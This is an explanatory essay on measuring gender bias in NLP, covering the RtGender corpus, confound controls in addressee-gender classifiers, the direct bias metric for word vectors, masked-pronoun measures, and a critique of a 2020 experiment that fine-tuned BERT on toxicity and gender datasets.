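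They fit earlier evidence. The labelling task was based on *A Community of Curious Souls* (Tsou, Thelwall and colleagues, 2014), which studied comments on TED talks and found that commenters were more emotional, positively or negatively, when the speaker was a woman. Commenters discussed the speaker more on YouTube and the content of the talk more on TED's own site, where RtGender's TED comments come from.

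When Voigt and colleagues analysed only the personal setting (Fitocracy and Reddit), the difference in how often responses were about the person vanished (b = 0.01, p = 0.87), and the difference in emotiveness shrank (b = 0.11, p = 0.046). They suggest that social distance makes gender bias worse, because people in a crowd may feel less responsible for how they treat a stranger.

That is plausible, but a simpler explanation for Reddit is that many responders there couldn't see the poster's gender, so they had less chance to react to it. The shrinkage in emotiveness may also be partly due to chance. With a p-value of 0.046, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.22, which includes the overall figure of 0.17.

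### Friendly comments and benevolent sexism

Responses to women were consistently more positive than responses to men, and Voigt and colleagues left open whether this was genuine warmth or benevolent sexism.

The psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske distinguished benevolent from hostile sexism in 1996. Hostile sexism disparages women. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises benevolent sexism as treating women as pure and in need of men's protection, which implies that they are weak and less competent. Benevolent sexism feels positive to the person who holds it, but people who score high on one kind tend to score high on the other.

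It is hard to say which comments this covers. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) used a language model to label parliamentary speeches by a strict standard. A speech had to attribute admired traits, such as purity or tenderness, to women as a class and use them to justify restricting women's roles. An invented Fitocracy reply like "Girls are too delicate for heavy weights, let the men do that" would qualify, but "Beautiful as always!" would not, because it is about one person and doesn't justify any restriction.

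Suppose a female senator's posts about trade attract thousands of comments like "Beautiful as always!" while her male colleagues' posts about trade attract arguments about trade. People are treating the senator differently because of her gender, even though no single comment proves it. RtGender is best suited to studying this kind of bias. Voigt and colleagues point out that many biases consist of small, systematic differences that people normally overlook and that become visible only in aggregate.

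Toxicity labels can't capture it, and a sexism detector might not either. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) notes that such systems often rely on words associated with overt sexism and miss forms that depend on context. In the senator's case, that context includes the replies other people received.

### How RtGender came to be called toxic speech

RtGender has no toxicity labels. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for rtGender* lists six fields for each row of the annotated part: the source, the poster's gender, the post, the response, the sentiment and the relevance. The sentiment label can't substitute for a toxicity label, because "I disagree with your vote" is negative but not toxic, and an annotator might mark an unwanted sexual remark as positive.

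The corpus contains abuse. Voigt and colleagues describe its Facebook comments as relatively unmoderated and quote one to the television anchor Megyn Kelly: "Cool story babe, now make me a sandwich". But they didn't search for hostile comments, and the labels can't show how common such comments are.

Chen, Mahoney and colleagues (2021), from the same research group as the 2020 study that compared RtGender with Jigsaw, nevertheless describe the two datasets as "two collections of toxic speech" in *Gender Bias and Under-Representation in Natural Language Processing Across Human Languages*. Matthews, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeat the phrase in an expanded report, *Is Machine Learning Speaking My Language?*

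Slides by Babaeianjelodar and colleagues correctly give RtGender's labels as "f and m", and describe the Jigsaw labels in terms of attacks on groups. But in their 2020 paper, they call both datasets extreme and incorrectly write that RtGender "specifically focuses on gender-based language". A typical reply to a senator's post about government spending has nothing to do with gender, and it is in the corpus only because the senator's gender is known.

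Fine-tuning BERT to predict gender on RtGender trains it to distinguish women from men, which could make its word vectors more gendered even if every comment were kind. A reader who mistakes RtGender for a toxicity dataset might instead conclude from an increase in gender bias after fine-tuning that abusive text makes a model more biased.

Wessel, Horych and colleagues (2023) relabelled RtGender in another way for *Introducing MBIB*, a benchmark for detecting media bias. They put the Jigsaw data under hate speech and 15,351 items from RtGender under gender bias, which they define as discrimination through underrepresentation or negative portrayal. They call RtGender's labels "gender perception" and reduce them to two categories. No original label records whether a response is biased, so the reduced labels can't be human judgements of bias either. RtGender supplies 46% of the data for that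 task. Wessel and colleagues report that gender bias was among the easier kinds to detect, which may partly reflect these substitute labels. (They also wrongly give Twitter as the source of the Jigsaw comments.)

### What a classifier can learn from addressee gender

A classifier trained to predict the poster's gender from a reply can use anything that differs between replies to women and replies to men. The Fitocracy comments contain several kinds of clue. Voigt and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they were associated with the commenter's gender and with the poster's gender.

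| Commenter and poster | Some of the most typical words |
|---|---|
| Man to man | bro, dude, buddy, squat, bench, gains |
| Woman to woman | girl, girlie, mama, gorgeous, yoga, walk |
| Man to woman | beautiful, smile, young, welcome, happy emoji |
| Woman to man | handsome, mister, haha, thanks, happy emoji |

"Bro" and "girlie" are terms of address, which reveal the poster's gender but are weak evidence of unequal treatment. "Squat" and "yoga" are topics. Someone who replies about yoga to a woman's post about yoga is treating her as they would treat a man who posted the same thing. "Beautiful" and "handsome" are remarks on appearance, which may be evidence of bias, depending on what the person posted.

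In some of the sources, topic is a particularly strong clue to the author's gender. Voigt and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict this from only the individual words in a post or talk. Its accuracy was 53.5% on Reddit, 57.7% on Fitocracy, 63.9% for politicians, 80.3% for public figures and 80.5% for TED talks. They presumably balanced the genders, because about three-quarters of the politicians are men and always guessing "man" would otherwise probably have beaten 63.9%. The TED figure is high partly because the organisers' choices mean that talks by women are more often about gendered topics.

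These accuracies are for posts, but replies are usually about the same subject as the post. A classifier given only the comments on a TED talk could therefore predict the speaker's gender from the topic, even if commenters treated men and women the same.

Researchers disagree about whether to count that as bias. Dinan and colleagues define bias statistically. They argue that in an unbiased world, texts would hardly differ by gender apart from words like "she", so a classifier would do little better than guessing. By that definition, a difference in topic is bias. Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Implicit Gender Bias*, ask more narrowly whether the same person would have received a different reply if their gender had been different.

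The statistical definition is enough for studying what a model like BERT learns, because the model can learn the link between women and certain topics whatever caused it. Claiming that commenters treat women differently requires the stricter definition.

### Removing the confounds

Field and Tsvetkov wanted to find biased comments in RtGender's Facebook data without asking people to label them, because people are often unaware of their own biases. They trained a classifier to predict the addressee's gender after removing clues that don't reflect bias. If the classifier could still confidently tell that a comment was addressed to a woman, the comment was likely to be biased.

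In one of their invented examples, the comment "UR hot!" is an unprompted remark about someone's looks when it replies to "I love tennis!", but a direct answer when it replies to "Do I look ok?" If women ask that question more often than men, a naive classifier will learn that "UR hot!" predicts that the person addressed is a woman, and will treat both replies as biased.

Field and Tsvetkov used propensity matching to control for differences in what men and women post. They trained a neural network to estimate, from the text of each post, the probability that a woman wrote it. They then paired each woman's post with the man's post that had the closest probability, discarded posts without a close match, and kept the same number of comments on each post in a pair. Paired posts didn't have to share a topic, only a similar estimated probability.

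Matching removed much of the imbalance. Before matching, the words most associated with female politicians included "sexual" and "assault", and those most associated with male politicians included "Obamacare" and "Iran". On a log-odds scale where zero means no association with either gender, the two most extreme scores shrank from -34.0 and 17.9 to -7.68 and 8.52. Matching also discarded most of the data, leaving only 256,000 of the 6.9 million training comments to politicians and 77,000 of the 4.2 million to public figures.

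Traits of the posters were harder to handle. The corpus has 184,000 comments to nine female tennis players and 29,000 to one male player, so the word "tennis" predicts a female poster. Matching can't fix this, because nobody can list every relevant trait, and some people, such as the senior senator from Massachusetts, have no counterpart.

Field and Tsvetkov used adversarial training here. For each comment, they calculated how strongly its words pointed to each individual in the training data. They then trained a network with three parts. An encoder turns the comment into a vector, a classifier predicts the addressee's gender from that vector, and an adversary tries to predict from the same vector which individuals the comment points to. The encoder and classifier learn by minimising the average of this sum over the training comments:

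loss = CE(predicted gender, true gender) + KL(adversary's prediction, uniform distribution)

The first term, the cross-entropy, falls as the gender predictions improve. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the adversary's prediction is from a uniform distribution, in which every individual is equally likely. To lower both terms, the encoder has to keep information about gender while losing information about particular people. Training alternates between the encoder and the adversary, which relearns to identify people from whatever clues remain.

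Finally, they replaced 66 overtly gendered terms with neutral ones, such as "person" for "woman", and removed the addressees' names.

### How much signal was left

Field and Tsvetkov tested the classifiers on comments to people who weren't in the training data, so that a classifier couldn't do well just by recognising individuals. They replaced the gendered words for all four versions in this table. The averages, calculated here from their published accuracy and recall, give equal weight to comments to women and to men, so guessing would score 50%.

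| Version (Field and Tsvetkov) | Public figures, accuracy | Public figures, average | Politicians, accuracy | Politicians, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other controls | 63.8% | 56% | 73.2% | 53% |
| Adversary | 65.1% | 57% | 77.1% | 52% |
| Matching | 56.0% | 52% | 46.7% | 51% |
| Matching and adversary | 59.7% | 57% | 51.4% | 53% |

The ordinary accuracies are misleading because 82% of the test comments to politicians were addressed to men, so always guessing "man" would have beaten every version. The averages are barely above chance even without matching or the adversary, so a typical Facebook comment contains little that reveals the addressee's gender once names and gendered words are removed. BERT might find more, since it is far larger than these networks, which had 4.2 million weights without the adversary.

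Field and Tsvetkov argue that adding the adversary helped the classifiers learn about women in general instead of particular women. The gain after matching on public figures supports this, but the training data covered only 63 public figures, with another 42 for validation and testing, so a different split might have given a different result. They were interested in the small share of comments about which the classifier was very confident, so they weren't aiming for high accuracy.

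They also tested whether the classifiers could recognise sexism from another source, a website where people report microaggressions, or subtle slights. Of 1,604 reports, 704 concerned gender and the rest race or other characteristics. If a classifier predicted that a remark was addressed to a woman, the researchers counted this as a prediction that it concerned gender.

Accuracy ranged from 49.9% to 64.2%, and answering "not gender" every time would have scored 56.1%. The politicians' comments gave the best result without matching or the adversary, and the worst with both. The worst version beat random guessing by 56.9 to 46.0 on F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, but answering "gender" every time would have scored 61. These results look like weak evidence of bias in the training comments, especially once the confounds are under control, though Field and Tsvetkov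 take them as a sign of strong bias.

### What the confident predictions had in common

Field and Tsvetkov took the 500 test comments that the classifier with both controls most confidently judged to be addressed to women, deleted one word at a time and recorded how much the classifier's confidence fell. For public figures, the most influential words were about appearance, love and sex, including "beautiful", "bellissima", "linda" and "sexo". The high-confidence comments also used sexual words about three times as often as a random sample of comments to women.

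This is good evidence that commenters focus on famous women's looks, though the classifier could have been relying on grammar as well as on the compliment. "Bellissima" (Italian) and "linda" (Spanish or Portuguese) are feminine forms, which would be "bellissimo" and "lindo" for a man, and the list of neutral replacements apparently didn't cover them.

For politicians, the results were mixed. Influential words included "force" and "situation" as well as "family" and "love". The classifier picked out one comment telling a congresswoman that she did not belong in politics and another calling its target a "DINO" ("Democrat in Name Only"). The first could be sexism or ordinary political hostility. The second applies only to Democrats, so it would predict a woman if a larger share of the women than of the men in the data were Democrats. State names also remained among the influential words in the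 training comments, which shows that the adversary hadn't removed every clue to individuals.

The method could not control for other confounds. Field and Tsvetkov matched posts by their text, but a comment may be responding to a photo, and actresses often post photos of themselves. Some comments may be addressed to other commenters. Women and men may also attract different commenters, in which case the replies would differ even if no commenter treated women and men differently. Field and Tsvetkov argue that a biased comment harms its recipient whoever wrote it, which is true but doesn't settle whether the difference comes from how people treat women or from who chooses to comment.

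Babaeianjelodar and colleagues describe none of these controls for the BERT model they fine-tuned on 10,000 lines of RtGender, so the model could have learned from words such as "bro", "girlie" and "tennis" as well as from any bias.

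## How direct bias measures gender in word vectors

Direct bias is the average absolute cosine between the vectors for a list of profession words and a gender direction, the line along which pairs like "she" and "he" differ most. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the measure for word2vec, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Babaeianjelodar and colleagues used it to compare BERT before and after fine-tuning.

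Simply counting which words appear together can mislead. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because people often leave common assumptions unsaid. A count would therefore make nursing look like a job for men, but in word2vec the vector for "nurse" is closer to the female words.

### Finding the gender direction

The calculation starts with ten pairs of words: she and he, her and his, woman and man, Mary and John, herself and himself, daughter and son, mother and father, gal and guy, girl and boy, and female and male. Using only one pair would be unreliable because words have other uses. "Man", for example, can refer to people in general, and it is a verb in "man the station".

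The next step is to centre each pair by subtracting the midpoint of its two vectors from both. Suppose "she" were (2, 5) and "he" were (4, 5). The midpoint is (3, 5), so the centred vectors are (-1, 0) and (1, 0). Centring removes the 5 that the words share and leaves only their difference.

Ten pairs give twenty centred vectors. Principal component analysis then finds the line along which they spread out most. This first component is the gender direction, g. In symbols, g is the vector of length 1 that makes the sum of (x · g)² over the twenty centred vectors x as large as possible. (Babaeianjelodar and colleagues call g the first eigenvalue, but an eigenvalue is a single number, so they must mean the eigenvector.)

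Bolukbasi and colleagues checked the pairs against human judgement. They asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and for words with a gender stereotype, such as "sewing". They guessed each word's gender from whether its vector was closer to the female or the male word in a pair. With "she" and "he", the guesses matched the crowd workers' judgement for 92% of the words gendered by definition and 89% of the stereotyped ones. The lowest figure for any pair on either list was 75%.

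### The formula and a small example

Bolukbasi and colleagues define direct bias as

DirectBias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

Here N is the set of profession words, |N| is the number of words in the set, w is the vector for one of them, and Σ means adding up the results for all of them. The cosine, cos(w, g), is the dot product of w and g divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and -1 if they point in opposite directions. The exponent c determines how much weight small cosines get.

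Imagine a model with only two dimensions and three professions, in which g = (1, 0) points towards the male words.

| Word | Vector | Cosine with g | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (-0.3, 0.95) | -0.301 | 1 | 0.301 | 0.091 |
| Engineer | (0.2, 0.98) | 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Accountant | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct bias (average) | | | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.044 |

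With c = 0, any overlap with g counts as full bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that this might suit decisions like college admissions, where even a slight preference by gender would be unacceptable. But real word vectors almost never have a cosine of exactly zero, so nearly every model would score 1. With c = 2, strongly gendered words dominate the average. Bolukbasi and colleagues used c = 1, as did Babaeianjelodar and colleagues. This gives the plain average of the absolute cosines, which is 0.167 in this example.

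Reversing the signs of the first coordinates makes "nurse" (0.3, 0.95) and "engineer" (-0.2, 0.98). Nursing is then the male profession and engineering the female one, but the score is still 0.167. It would also be 0.167 if both words leaned male. Direct bias therefore doesn't show the direction of a stereotype or distinguish a stereotype from a tilt towards one gender that all professions share.

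Dropping the absolute value would not solve this, because opposite stereotypes would cancel out. The signed average in the table is only -0.034. A better check is to compare the signed cosines with people's opinions. Bolukbasi and colleagues had ten crowd workers rate how stereotyped each occupation was, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions between "she" and "he". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female extreme, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the male extreme. This is reasonable evidence that the direction in word2vec reflects real stereotypes. Direct bias scores for other models lack this evidence unless someone repeats the check.

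### The score that chance would produce

Even a model that encoded no information about gender would have a direct bias above zero, because random vectors are rarely exactly perpendicular to g. The chance level depends on d, the number of dimensions.

Take a random vector of length 1 and rotate the axes so that g is the first axis. The cosine with g is then the vector's first coordinate. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. When d is large, the coordinate approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The average absolute value of such a variable is its standard deviation times √(2/π), so

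chance level ≈ √(2/(πd))

Random vectors would score 0.029 on average in BERT's 768 dimensions and 0.046 in word2vec's 300. With 320 random profession vectors in BERT's dimensions, the score would fall between about 0.026 and 0.031 in 95% of cases.

Bolukbasi and colleagues reported a direct bias of 0.08 for word2vec on 327 occupations, and took this as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. This value is about 1.7 times the chance level. With so many words, the difference is too large to be luck, but comparing the value with zero rather than with the chance level would overstate the effect.

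In *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025), of the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, measured signed cosines for 58,264 words of all kinds. For word2vec, the standard deviations ranged from 5.8 to 7.6 across six characteristics including gender, apparently in hundredths. They saw this as large variability between words, but cosines between random 300-dimensional vectors would have a standard deviation of 5.8 on the same scale.

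The formula assumes that vectors are equally likely to point in any direction and are independent of each other. BERT's vectors do not meet these assumptions, so 0.029 is only a rough estimate of the score an unbiased BERT would get.

### From fixed vectors to BERT

To apply the formula to BERT, a researcher first has to decide how to represent a word such as "nurse" as a single vector. BERT gives a word a different vector in each sentence and at each layer, and it splits some words into pieces that each have their own vector.

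Babaeianjelodar and colleagues added the vectors from the last four of BERT's twelve layers. For terms with several pieces, such as "adjunct professor", they also added the pieces' vectors. A cosine doesn't depend on a vector's length, so the larger sum for a long term doesn't by itself affect the score. But layers and pieces with longer vectors have more weight in the sum, so scaling the vectors to equal length before averaging them could give a different score.

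They do not report whether they placed the words in sentences, or which sentences they used. This matters because a word's BERT vector depends heavily on its context. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, collected the vectors that BERT and two other models gave the same word in different sentences. On average, the best single vector for a word explained less than 5% of the variation, after an adjustment for the similarity that all words share. Words like "the" and "of" varied the most, because they appear in so many contexts. The gender direction depends on the vectors for "she" and "he", which may vary just as much because pronouns also appear in many contexts.

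Feeding BERT single words avoids having to choose a sentence to put them in, but it seems to work badly. When Dwyer and colleagues did this, nearly all the words that came out as most gendered, or most associated with traits such as age and disability, were unrelated to the trait. BERT also got 53 of 95 analogies wrong, compared with 22 for word2vec. Dwyer and colleagues note that BERT's designers didn't intend it for isolated words.

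A more careful option is to use many real sentences, as Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019) did in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* with ELMo, an earlier model whose vectors also depend on context. They randomly selected news sentences containing a gendered word, swapped in the opposite word, and calculated the gender direction from the differences between the two words' vectors. For the professions, they used only sentences without any of the gendered words, so that a nearby "she" couldn't make "nurse" look more female. They chose ELMo over BERT because ELMo produces one vector for each whole word.

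Basta and colleagues compared ELMo's direct bias of 0.03 with word2vec's 0.08 and concluded that vectors that depend on context have less direct bias. Part of the difference, however, comes from the number of dimensions. ELMo's standard vectors have 1,024, for which the chance level is 0.025. Relative to chance, the gap is smaller, with ELMo at about 1.2 times its chance level and word2vec at about 1.7 times its own. The two models were also trained on different texts, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of context.

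Ethayarajh also found that vectors for the same word in different sentences were still more alike than vectors for different words. When he built a single vector for each word from its many uses, these vectors did better than older fixed vectors on many standard tests. A direct bias score based on a large sample of sentences could therefore be meaningful for BERT, even though a score based on one sentence, or none, might not be.

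### How much depends on the word lists

The profession list is supposed to contain only gender-neutral words. Babaeianjelodar and colleagues took theirs from Bolukbasi and colleagues' published files, which have 320 words instead of the reported 327, and noticed that it includes "actress", "waitress", "ballerina", "dad", "nun" and "housewife". It also has "businesswoman" and 17 words that end in "-man", such as "policeman" and "salesman". At least 24 words, or 7.5% of the list, are therefore gendered by form or meaning. A model that correctly treats "actress" as female gets a higher direct bias score for doing so.

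The effect could be large. If those 24 words had an average absolute cosine of 0.30 and the others 0.05, the score would be 0.069 instead of 0.05. Babaeianjelodar and colleagues left the list unchanged and planned to try a modified one later.

Using the same list for every model makes comparisons fairer, since the gendered words affect all the scores, but the size of the effect can still change from model to model. Training BERT to predict gender might push "actress" and "policeman" further apart without changing "nurse" or "engineer". Direct bias would then rise even though no stereotype had become stronger. Reporting the score with and without the gendered words would show whether they caused the rise.

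The choice of gendered pairs also matters. Dwyer and colleagues used 42 pairs, including "governess" and "governor", which differ in much more than gender. For five of their six sets of vectors, including BERT's, the first component explained no more than 40% of the variation between the pairs, compared with the roughly 60% that they attribute to Bolukbasi and colleagues. They conclude that the direction missed most of the information about gender. That may be too harsh, because a single direction will usually explain a smaller share of the differences among 42 pairs than among ten. Still, the low share means that BERT's gender direction was less clear-cut than the term suggests.

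Other cosine measures have the same weakness. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) checks whether one group of words is closer than another to a third, such as words about work. Earlier researchers had used it to show that word2vec associates men with work and women with family. Dwyer and colleagues found no significant association in the same vectors. They suspect this is because they represented gender with words like "he" and "she", whereas the earlier researchers used names.

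### Bias outside the gender direction

Gender can also affect how close neutral words are to each other. In word2vec, "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", which would remain true if someone deleted every explicitly gendered word. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this indirect bias. To measure it for two words w and v, they removed each vector's component along g, rescaled what was left to length 1 to get w′ and v′, and calculated

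β(w, v) = (w · v − w′ · v′) / (w · v)

This is the share of the similarity between two words that disappears when the gender direction is removed. It was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball" but only 2% for "footballer" and "football", which are similar for an obvious reason unrelated to gender.

Removing the component along g from every neutral word reduces direct bias to zero by definition. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether it also removes the stereotypes. They took the 500 most female and 500 most male words in word2vec, leaving out words like "mother", and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. Before the removal, the clusters matched the words' original gender associations 99.9% of the time. Afterwards they still matched 92.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on 1,000 such words predicted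 the original association of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before the removal.

This is because most pairs of words stay about as similar as they were. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Dwyer and colleagues repeated the classifier test with a simpler method on six sets of vectors, including BERT's, and accuracy was above 77% for every set.

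This is a serious problem for removing bias and a smaller one for measuring it. Gonen and Goldberg call the gender direction "a great indicator of bias", and they used it to decide which words were biased. Their results mean that a low score is weak evidence that a model is unbiased, but they don't undermine a high score in the same way.

Basta and colleagues found that ELMo's direct bias score was misleadingly low. For each profession, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours were stereotypically female or male, and compared this with the profession's original bias. The correlation averaged 0.89, higher than the 0.747 that Gonen and Goldberg had found for word2vec. ELMo therefore grouped professions more strongly by gender than word2vec did, despite its lower direct bias.

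### Unevenly spread vectors

Cosines are easiest to interpret when vectors point in all directions equally often, so that two random words have an average cosine of about zero. Ethayarajh found that BERT's vectors lie in a narrow cone, which gives random words a clearly positive average cosine. This unevenness is generally worse in the upper layers, and in BERT it was much worse in the second-to-last layer than in the last. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) instead reports a steady rise through the layers. In both accounts, the last four layers, which Babaeianjelodar and colleagues used, are among the most uneven.

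A component shared by all of BERT's vectors could raise or lower direct bias. Suppose the average cosine between random words is 0.4. In a vector of length 1, the shared component has length √0.4, or about 0.63. If it is at right angles to g, it only shortens the rest of the vector, and the chance level falls from 0.029 to 0.022. But if it has a cosine of just 0.1 with g, it adds 0.063 to every word's cosine with g. The score would then be more than twice the usual chance level, even if no profession were more gendered than another.

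Centring the pairs helps because it removes whatever "she" and "he" have in common before g is calculated. This should leave g nearly at right angles to the common component, but doesn't guarantee it. Of the six models in Dwyer and colleagues' results, BERT had by far the largest average signed cosine with the gender direction. They interpret this as bias spread throughout BERT's word vectors. A common component that overlaps with g seems a likelier explanation, since most of the 58,264 words have nothing to do with gender, yet they leaned the same way on average.

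Ethayarajh corrected for this by measuring the average cosine between random words in each layer and subtracting it from his results. A similar correction for direct bias would subtract the average vector of many random words from each profession's vector. Babaeianjelodar and colleagues describe no such correction. A correction would still be needed when comparing versions of the same model, because fine-tuning could change the common component too.

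A few unusually large numbers in each vector could also distort cosines. If 767 of the 768 numbers were about 1 in size and the last was always 30, the last would contribute 900 of the squared length of about 1,667. Two such vectors would have a cosine of about 0.54 even if their other numbers were unrelated. Rescaling each dimension to the same typical size would prevent this, but it would also change g, so the scores would no longer be comparable with those from unscaled vectors.

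Some cosine measures can still be useful for fine-tuned models despite these problems. In *A Two-Axis Framework for Comparing Bias Metrics in Encoder-Only Language Models* (2026), Hosseinpour found that ranking seven toxicity classifiers by a cosine measure other than direct bias gave a similar order to ranking them by their false positive gaps.

### Predicting masked words instead

BERT learned to predict masked words, so researchers can also measure its bias by masking a pronoun and comparing the probabilities it gives to "he" and "she". This method doesn't require choosing layers, adding up word pieces or finding a gender direction.

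In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) tried direct bias and other cosine measures before switching to this approach. They concluded that cosine methods were insufficient for models like BERT, but published no direct bias scores, so readers can't compare the two approaches on the same models.

Their own measure, MALoR, uses 60 occupations and 51 sentences such as "___ dreams of being a good engineer". For each occupation, they averaged the base-2 logarithm of P(he)/P(she) over the sentences. They then averaged the absolute values of these results over the occupations. A score of 0 means both pronouns are equally likely for every occupation, and a score of 1 means one pronoun is typically twice as likely as the other. They did the same with "his" and "her" and with common first names.

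| Model (Hossain and colleagues) | He or she | His or her | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1.27 | 2.51 | 1.37 |
| BERT-large | 1.98 | 2.55 | 1.82 |
| DistilBERT | 0.63 | 2.09 | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1.64 | 1.58 | Not measured |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.79 | 1.81 | Not measured |
| ALBERT-base | 0.62 | 2.58 | Not measured |
| ALBERT-large | 0.25 | 2.26 | Not measured |

In BERT-base, the smaller version, which Babaeianjelodar and colleagues fine-tuned, one of "he" and "she" was typically 2.4 times as likely as the other. For "his" and "her", the ratio was 5.7. These ratios are easier to understand than a cosine of 0.05.

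ALBERT-base's bias ranking also depends on which pronouns are tested and the sentences around them. It has the second-lowest score for "he" and "she" but the highest for "his" and "her". Names could not be tested in RoBERTa and ALBERT because many names are not single units in those models' vocabularies.

MALoR also drops the sign, just as direct bias does. A model that made "he" 2.4 times as likely as "she" for every occupation, including nurses, would get the same 1.27 as BERT-base. Separate evidence of stereotypes comes from Hossain and colleagues, who report that BERT favoured male words for engineers and scientists and female words for nurses and librarians.

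One way to separate stereotypes from a general preference for "he" is to compare each pronoun's probability with its probability when the occupation is masked too. If "he" is twice as likely as "she" in both cases, the occupation makes no difference, so the corrected score is zero. *Evaluating Bias in Low Resource MLMs* (Habib, Meem and Hridi, 2025) studied Bengali versions of BERT with 64,800 test sentences, using scores corrected for these prior probabilities.

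Hossain and colleagues say one strength of MALoR is that it responds to attempts to reduce bias. When they continued BERT-base's pre-training on about 6,500 news sentences, half of them copies with the gender swapped, its MALoR score for "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08. But they chose sentences that mentioned the same 60 occupations as the test, so the drop doesn't show that the model became less biased about anything else.

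Masked-word measures are also hard to apply to a toxicity classifier, because fine-tuning replaces the layer that predicts words with one that predicts labels. A researcher could put the old layer back, but fine-tuning would have changed the vectors it receives, so odd predictions might only reflect a mismatch between the old layer and the new vectors. Direct bias uses only the vectors, so researchers can calculate it for BERT before and after any kind of fine-tuning.

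## Fine-tuning BERT on Jigsaw and RtGender: the 2020 experiment

Babaeianjelodar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately on ten datasets and found that direct bias rose each time. RtGender raised the score most, from 0.0509 to 0.1271. Jigsaw raised it to 0.0628, less than most of the ordinary language tasks they included for comparison did.

### How they ran the experiment

The researchers fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT, using the form that ignores capitalisation. Eight of the datasets came from GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a standard collection of English tasks such as judging grammar and recognising paraphrases. They also trained BERT to classify comments as toxic or not toxic, using 3,377 lines of Jigsaw, and to predict the original poster's gender from the replies, using 10,000 lines of RtGender.

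Each run went through the data three times (three epochs) in batches of 16 examples, adjusting BERT's weights slightly after each batch. That makes about 630 updates for Jigsaw, 1,900 for RtGender and 74,000 for the largest GLUE dataset. Babaeianjelodar and colleagues did 20 runs per dataset because chance affects each one. The new layer starts with random weights, and dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Based on their running times, the whole experiment took about 34 days on one consumer graphics card.

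They then calculated each model's gender direction and direct bias from its last four layers, using the ten pairs of gendered words and the 320 profession words.

| Training data | Task | Lines | Accuracy | Direct bias | Change from base (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base BERT) | | | | 0.0509 | |
| QNLI | Does this sentence answer the question? | 104,744 | 91.5% | 0.0519 | +2% |
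| SST-2 | Is this film review positive? | 67,350 | 92.5% | 0.0572 | +12% |
| Jigsaw | Is this comment toxic? | 3,377 | 95.3% | 0.0628 | +23% |
| QQP | Do these two questions mean the same? | 363,871 | 90.8% | 0.0629 | +24% |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from the other? | 2,491 | 68.8% | 0.0667 | +31% |
| MNLI | Does one sentence support or contradict the other, or neither? | 392,703 | 83.8% | 0.0718 | +41% |
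| WNLI | What does the pronoun refer to? | 636 | 52% | 0.0753 | +48% |
| MRPC | Do these two news sentences mean the same? | 3,669 | 86.1% | 0.0802 | +58% |
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 8,551 | 81.6% | 0.0963 | +89% |
| RtGender | Is the original poster a woman or a man? | 10,000 | 81% | 0.1271 | +150% |

None of the GLUE tasks is about gender stereotypes, so their results show roughly how much the score varies for other reasons. The eight GLUE scores average 0.070, with a standard deviation of 0.014. RtGender's score is a clear outlier, about four standard deviations above that average. Jigsaw's is half a standard deviation below it, so training on toxic comments had no more effect than training on film reviews, paraphrases and grammar.

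Dataset size doesn't explain the difference between the two. RTE and MRPC are close to Jigsaw in size, but both scored higher. The largest datasets didn't have the largest effects either. The four GLUE datasets with more than 60,000 lines average 0.061, and the four smaller ones average 0.080.

### What Babaeianjelodar and colleagues concluded

The researchers expected the RtGender result because they regarded that dataset as focused on gendered language. The Jigsaw result surprised them because that dataset is described as containing toxic comments about gender. They read the comments and found that most of the toxic ones were about race or sexuality.

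The researchers concluded that a dataset's description doesn't reliably indicate how it will affect a model's bias. Training on grammar examples can leave a model with a higher bias score than training on abusive text. They therefore recommend that developers calculate and publish bias scores for training data, especially for pre-trained models that other people will reuse in hiring, housing or credit. As an example of the danger, they cite a recruiting program that Amazon abandoned after it marked down graduates of women's colleges.

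The recommendation makes sense only if direct bias measures the same thing in every fine-tuned model. CoLA's high score could mean that a grammar dataset carries hidden gender bias, but it could equally mean that the score responds to things other than bias. In that case, publishing the score for every dataset would mislead developers. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because Babaeianjelodar and colleagues had no second measure of bias for comparison.

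### Mistakes and gaps in the paper

Babaeianjelodar and colleagues write that eight of the ten datasets raised the score, but their table shows an increase for all ten. They may have discounted QNLI and SST-2, which had the smallest increases, though they don't mention doing so.

They also say the Jigsaw comments come from Wikipedia, but their link leads to the 2019 competition, whose comments come from news sites. They probably used the 2019 data, because they describe comments that attack people by race, gender, religion and disability, and only the 2019 data have labels for those identities. Their 3,377 lines are about 0.2% of that dataset, and they don't explain how they chose those lines.

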